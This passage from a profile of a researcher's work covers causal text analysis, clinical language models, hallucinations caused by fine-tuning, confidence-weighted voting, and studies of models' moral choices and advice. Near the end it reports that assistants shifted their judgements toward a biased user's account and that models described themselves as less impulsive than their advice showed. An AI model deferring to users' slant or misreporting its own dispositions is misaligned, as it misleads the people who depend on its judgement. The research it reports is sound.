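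Feldman and colleagues proved that the remaining error is at most 2Lδ. Here δ is a limit on how much the texts' other properties still differ between the two groups after the adjustment, and L is how strongly the outcome can respond to those properties. The guarantee is useful only if both are small, which researchers usually cannot check because they cannot measure the other properties separately.

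To test the correction, they generated 607,500 texts with three models and simulated the outcomes, with a true average effect of 5. For features that steered reasonably well, the average errors were:

| Model | Whole representation | Residualized by dimension | First dimension dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

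The correction removed most of the error for these features. For features that steered poorly, residualizing by dimension sometimes failed badly. Qwen's average error was 379, compared with 1.78 for the whole representation and 0.80 after dropping the first dimension.

The test also favoured the method. The researchers calculated the simulated outcomes from the residualized representations, so the controls contained everything that affected the outcome apart from the treatment and random noise. The paper includes no experiment with human readers. With real readers, residualization could remove a confounder along with the treatment. For example, if insulting replies also tend to oppose the ban, subtracting everything that insults predict removes some of the information about opposition.

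### Untestable assumptions and larger models

The main objection to this work is that its causal assumptions may be wrong in ways the data cannot reveal. In the survey, Feder and colleagues accept that unmeasured confounders are probably everywhere in language. They reply, as Feder did for CausaLM, that causal methods at least force researchers to state their assumptions.

Testing a classifier at another hospital shows whether its predictions have improved, even if the assumptions behind its training data were false. Feder and colleagues similarly argue that any bias in the notes they generate matters only if it harms the classifier. Estimates of causal effects cannot be checked this way, because nobody can observe the same reader's first reaction to both versions of a text.

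Other researchers have had mixed results with counterfactual training data. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) cites experiments in which such data did little to improve performance in new conditions. It also cites Joshi and He's explanation that the edits were too similar to one another. Adding two constraints to the training produced gains of 1.0 to 5.9%.

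A further objection is that large models may generalise well without causal methods. The experiments on doctors' notes cannot settle this. GPT-3 did worse than the much smaller PubMed BERT at finding clues to identity, but it dates from 2020. Someone could now ask a general-purpose model for a diagnosis without training it on any hospital's records, so it could not learn the habits of that hospital's caregivers. It might still have learned other shortcuts, and it is not known whether causal augmentation would help.

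Sparse autoencoders also compete with simpler tools. Feldman and colleagues cite benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 in which they did worse than other methods, including at steering. The researchers responded by scoring each feature on how steadily it responds to steering and how coherent the text remains. Features from the models' middle layers scored best. These scores help researchers choose among features, but the paper does not compare the steered texts with text produced by a simple prompt such as "be more insulting".

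Estimating how a text affects its readers will remain difficult even as language models become more capable. Better models can produce cleaner variations of a text, but their richer representations also predict the treatment more accurately, which leaves fewer comparable texts from which to estimate the treatment's effect.

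## What has he worked on at Google, and what has he found about models' knowledge and values?

At Google, Feder has worked on software for reading doctors' notes, on comparisons between language models and the brain, and on what language models know and recommend. His teams found that teaching a model new facts can damage its recall of old ones, and that models give nearly uniform advice on questions that divide people. Other researchers led most of these studies. One of the two main studies of values dates from his time at Columbia.

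### Hospital notes and brain recordings

Doctors record their reasoning in a part of the hospital note called the assessment and plan. It is richer than billing codes but harder for software to use. In *Structured Understanding of Assessment and Plans in Clinical Documentation* (2022), Doron Yaya-Stupp, Feder and others released more than 30,000 labels for 579 notes from MIMIC-III, the Boston hospital collection. The labels mark a patient's active problems, the doctor's assessment of them and the next steps, such as a laboratory test. According to the abstract on Feder's Google Research page, the team's models reached an F1 score of 0.88 out of 1, close to human performance.

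A model trained on such notes may memorise details about patients. In *Learning and Evaluating a Differentially Private Pre-trained Language Model* (2021), Shlomo Hoory, Feder and others trained a version of BERT with *differential privacy*, a guarantee that limits how much any one training record can influence the result. In the basic definition, adding or removing a record can multiply the probability of any training result by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. The published abstract reports ε = 1 with only a small loss of performance. (The abstract on the Google Research page gives 0.5, a stronger guarantee.)

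Labelling medical notes by hand is slow and expensive. *LLMs Accelerate Annotation for Medical Information Extraction* (2023) combined a language model with human annotators, which reduced the human work and kept accuracy high. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Akshay Goel first and Feder last of the 13 authors. In this field, the last place usually goes to a senior researcher who guided the project.

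Feder also co-wrote *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022) with Ariel Goldstein, Uri Hasson and at least 22 others. Nine people listened to a 30-minute podcast while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers found evidence that the brain predicts the next word before the listener hears it, as a language model does, and then registers how surprising the actual word is. Because neighbouring words are related, such a study has to rule out that the signal is only a response to the current word. In a 2024 follow-up with three participants, the team turned the brain activity for each word into a list of numbers. They could predict the list for a word they had left out by using its relationship to the other words in a language model's representations.

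### New facts and old answers

After a language model's main training, developers *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of examples that show how it should respond. Some of these examples contain facts the model has not learned, and several researchers suspected that such examples teach it to *hallucinate*, or state falsehoods as fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Feder was the fifth of seven authors.

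The researchers first had to find out what the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded its top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, 170 answers in all, and sorted the facts into four groups:

| Group | Which answers were right? | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every top answer | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
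| Maybe known | Some top answers | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | No top answers, but some sampled ones | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | None | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of these facts and tested it on other questions. When half the training facts were known and half unknown, the model learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Its test accuracy peaked at 43.0% early in training, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all, and its accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

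Long training alone could have caused the fall. To check, Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts and trained again. Accuracy at the peak hardly changed, but most of the later decline disappeared. They also trained on one group of facts at a time:

| Training facts | Test accuracy, early stop | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Highly known facts only, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
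| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes on unknown facts, the model got only 55.8% of the highly known facts right, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Training on "maybe known" facts worked better than training on the facts it knew best, because it improved the model's answers to other "maybe known" questions and barely reduced its accuracy on the rest.

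A simple equation describes the pattern across the mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. If half the facts are unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones has k = 0.5 and u = 0.05, which gives 40.1%. Once it has learned everything, u rises to 0.5 and the result falls to 36.4%. Performance also fell on kinds of questions absent from the training data.

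Stopping training early avoids most of the harm, as does removing the unknown facts. Another remedy is to keep the unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". The model was then right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, however long it was trained, but it declined to answer more than 40% of all questions.

The study's main weakness was that it tested only one model, on short factual questions. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), who did not include Feder, reproduced the effect on three open models from the Qwen and Llama families in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. As the models learned new facts, their accuracy on previously known facts fell by about 15 percentage points.

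They also questioned the original explanation. Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge, in which case any unknown fact should do harm. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts. Facts about made-up places with realistic names caused a lot of forgetting, but facts about random strings of characters caused almost none, even when there were a million of them. This suggests that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. Penalizing the model when its outputs drifted from those of an earlier copy cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

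The mix of known and new facts in the training data also matters. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies with four types of fact, such as a person's birth year and university. Even a small number of new facts did serious harm if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. Training on new facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in the question. Including a few known facts near the end of training restored that attention and repaired much of the damage.

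### Weighing answers by confidence

If a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, one remedy is to ask it many times and take the most common answer. This method, called *self-consistency*, takes a lot of computation because the model has to write out its reasoning each time. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, reduced the computation needed by giving more weight to answers the model was more confident in. Feder was the fourth of seven authors.

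After each answer, the researchers ask the model to rate its confidence as 0 or 1, and take the probability it assigns to "1" as its confidence, c. The weight of answer i is

exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T)

where the sum covers all the answers and T controls how much confidence matters. Suppose that three attempts at a problem give 12, 12 and 15, with confidences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. A plain vote picks 12. With T = 0.2, the weights are 0.16, 0.10 and 0.74, so 15 wins. With T = 1, they are 0.31, 0.28 and 0.41, so 12 wins. The researchers chose T separately for each model, using a tenth of the data.

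They tested nine open models on four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. On average, ten weighted answers were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted ones, a 46% reduction in the number of answers needed. With five weighted answers, the reduction was 41%. For the same number of answers, weighting improved accuracy by only 1.1 to 1.6% in relative terms.

The usual test of a confidence score is *calibration*: of the answers with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. But the best-calibrated method saved the least:

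| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Right answer scored higher | Saving with ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states a score from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of "1" | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

A model could be perfectly calibrated by giving 95% confidence to every answer on easy questions and 5% to every answer on hard ones, but those scores would not help it choose between two answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measured how often a right answer got a higher confidence score than a wrong one to the same question, and this measure correctly predicted the savings.

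They conclude that language models can judge their own answers effectively. The best method's 62.3% beats chance (50%) but is a weak signal for any single answer. Picking the most confident answer and ignoring the vote did worse than ordinary self-consistency. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every provider offers.

### Moral beliefs

At Columbia, Feder co-wrote a survey of models' moral choices, as third of four authors, with Blei last. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 1,367 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 clear scenarios, one action is plainly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. The other 680 are ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. (The paper also gives the total as 1,767, but the two sets add up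 to 1,367.)

Models may choose differently when the wording or the order of the options changes. The researchers therefore asked each question in six forms, several times each, and averaged the results. They measured uncertainty by *entropy*:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the probability of choosing the first action. Entropy is 1 for an even split, 0.72 for an 80–20 split and 0 when the model always makes the same choice.

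A model can also have high entropy because its answers depend on the order of the options. If it always picks the first option, it will choose each action half the time when the researchers swap the order, so its overall entropy is 1, but its entropy for any one form of the question is 0. Scherrer and colleagues reported entropy within each form and consistency across forms separately to distinguish such a model from one that is uncertain about which action to choose.

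Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Several small OpenAI models seemed uncertain even in clear cases, mostly because their answers changed with the form of the question. Some larger models had clear preferences in ambiguous cases, favoring one action over the other by about 80–20 on average. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely with one another. All four, for instance, refused to assist the mother's suicide. The correlations between their choices were at least 0.75, compared with at most 0.28 between their choices and those of the open models.

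Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had produced this agreement. The survey cannot confirm this, because the commercial models also differed from the open ones in size and training data. Testing the explanation would require training copies of one model with and without the preference data.

### Advice on everyday dilemmas

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) measured how people divide on everyday dilemmas, which the moral survey had not done for its ambiguous scenarios. Feder was the last of 11 authors. They took 155 statements from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and used a language model to turn each into 16 requests for advice. Of these 2,480 requests, 2,262 remained after human review. For each one, ten people from a pool of 550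 chose the better action, and 25 models each gave advice 20 times.

When people were evenly divided, a typical model still gave the same advice more than 91% of the time. Switching to another company's assistant would not make the advice much more varied, since single answers from ten different models agreed at least 83% of the time. If each of the ten had tossed a coin instead, they would still have agreed about 62% of the time on average.

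The instructions contributed to this apparent overconfidence. The researchers told the models to recommend one action, while people could also choose "neutral" and did so in 7% of cases. A model that found one option only slightly better might recommend it every time. The study shows that the models' advice is uniform, but not how sure they were. Uniform advice matters when one assistant advises millions of people, though the researchers do not argue that an assistant should vary its advice to match public opinion.

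Where at least 80% of people agreed, some of the leading models recommended the opposite in 15–20% of cases, and smaller models did so more often. In one scenario, a sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people said to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking. In another, 90% of people thought a manager should hide their fear of layoffs from a worried team, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

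Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked the models how much they agreed with the original statements, reworded as rules for giving advice. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. Yet in scenarios where people disagreed, most of the models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. A developer who relied on the questionnaire would have misjudged these models. The study does not show whether people's own answers to the questionnaire would have predicted their choices better.

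Most models in the 2023 study were uncertain about ambiguous questions, while those in the 2026 study were not. This apparent disagreement could reflect changes in the models or in the method. The 2023 figures average over six forms of each question, which adds uncertainty when a model's answer depends on the wording, whereas in 2026 the researchers repeated the same request.

### What can these tests show about alignment?

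An AI system is aligned if it behaves as people intend and in keeping with their values. Tests like these can reveal a failure of alignment, such as advice that nearly everyone rejects, but a good score is weaker evidence that a model is aligned. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model's answers in a sample of situations do not reveal the dispositions behind them, because different dispositions can produce the same answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests, likewise warns that results in line with human morals need not imply stable moral beliefs.

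Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard. Most of the 550 participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and a majority can be wrong. The manager's team might well prefer honesty.

Feder's most recent study of advice, *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by using questions with a known answer. He was the last of nine authors. The researchers used a language model to play a group of people, one of whom had a hidden motive. For example, a colleague might be truly supportive or secretly undermining the user. The simulated user then described the events to an assistant, which had to work out the motive.

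Judging from the user's first message, the majority of ten human raters was right in 88% of cases, while none of the 12 models tested was right in more than 81%. The majority of ten people is a demanding standard because it cancels out individual mistakes. Four models from the Claude and Gemma families gave no clear answer in more than a third of cases, although the prompt told them to choose.

The researchers also intervened in the simulation, keeping the events the same and changing only the user's attitude, with a sentence that inclined the user towards the wrong motive. The assistants' judgements shifted with the user's account. Because the events were fixed, the shift is a causal effect of the kind that Feder has studied since CaCE, though it includes the effect of any details that the biased user left out. To learn what produces the shift inside the model, researchers would have to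 intervene on the model's representations, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* recommends.
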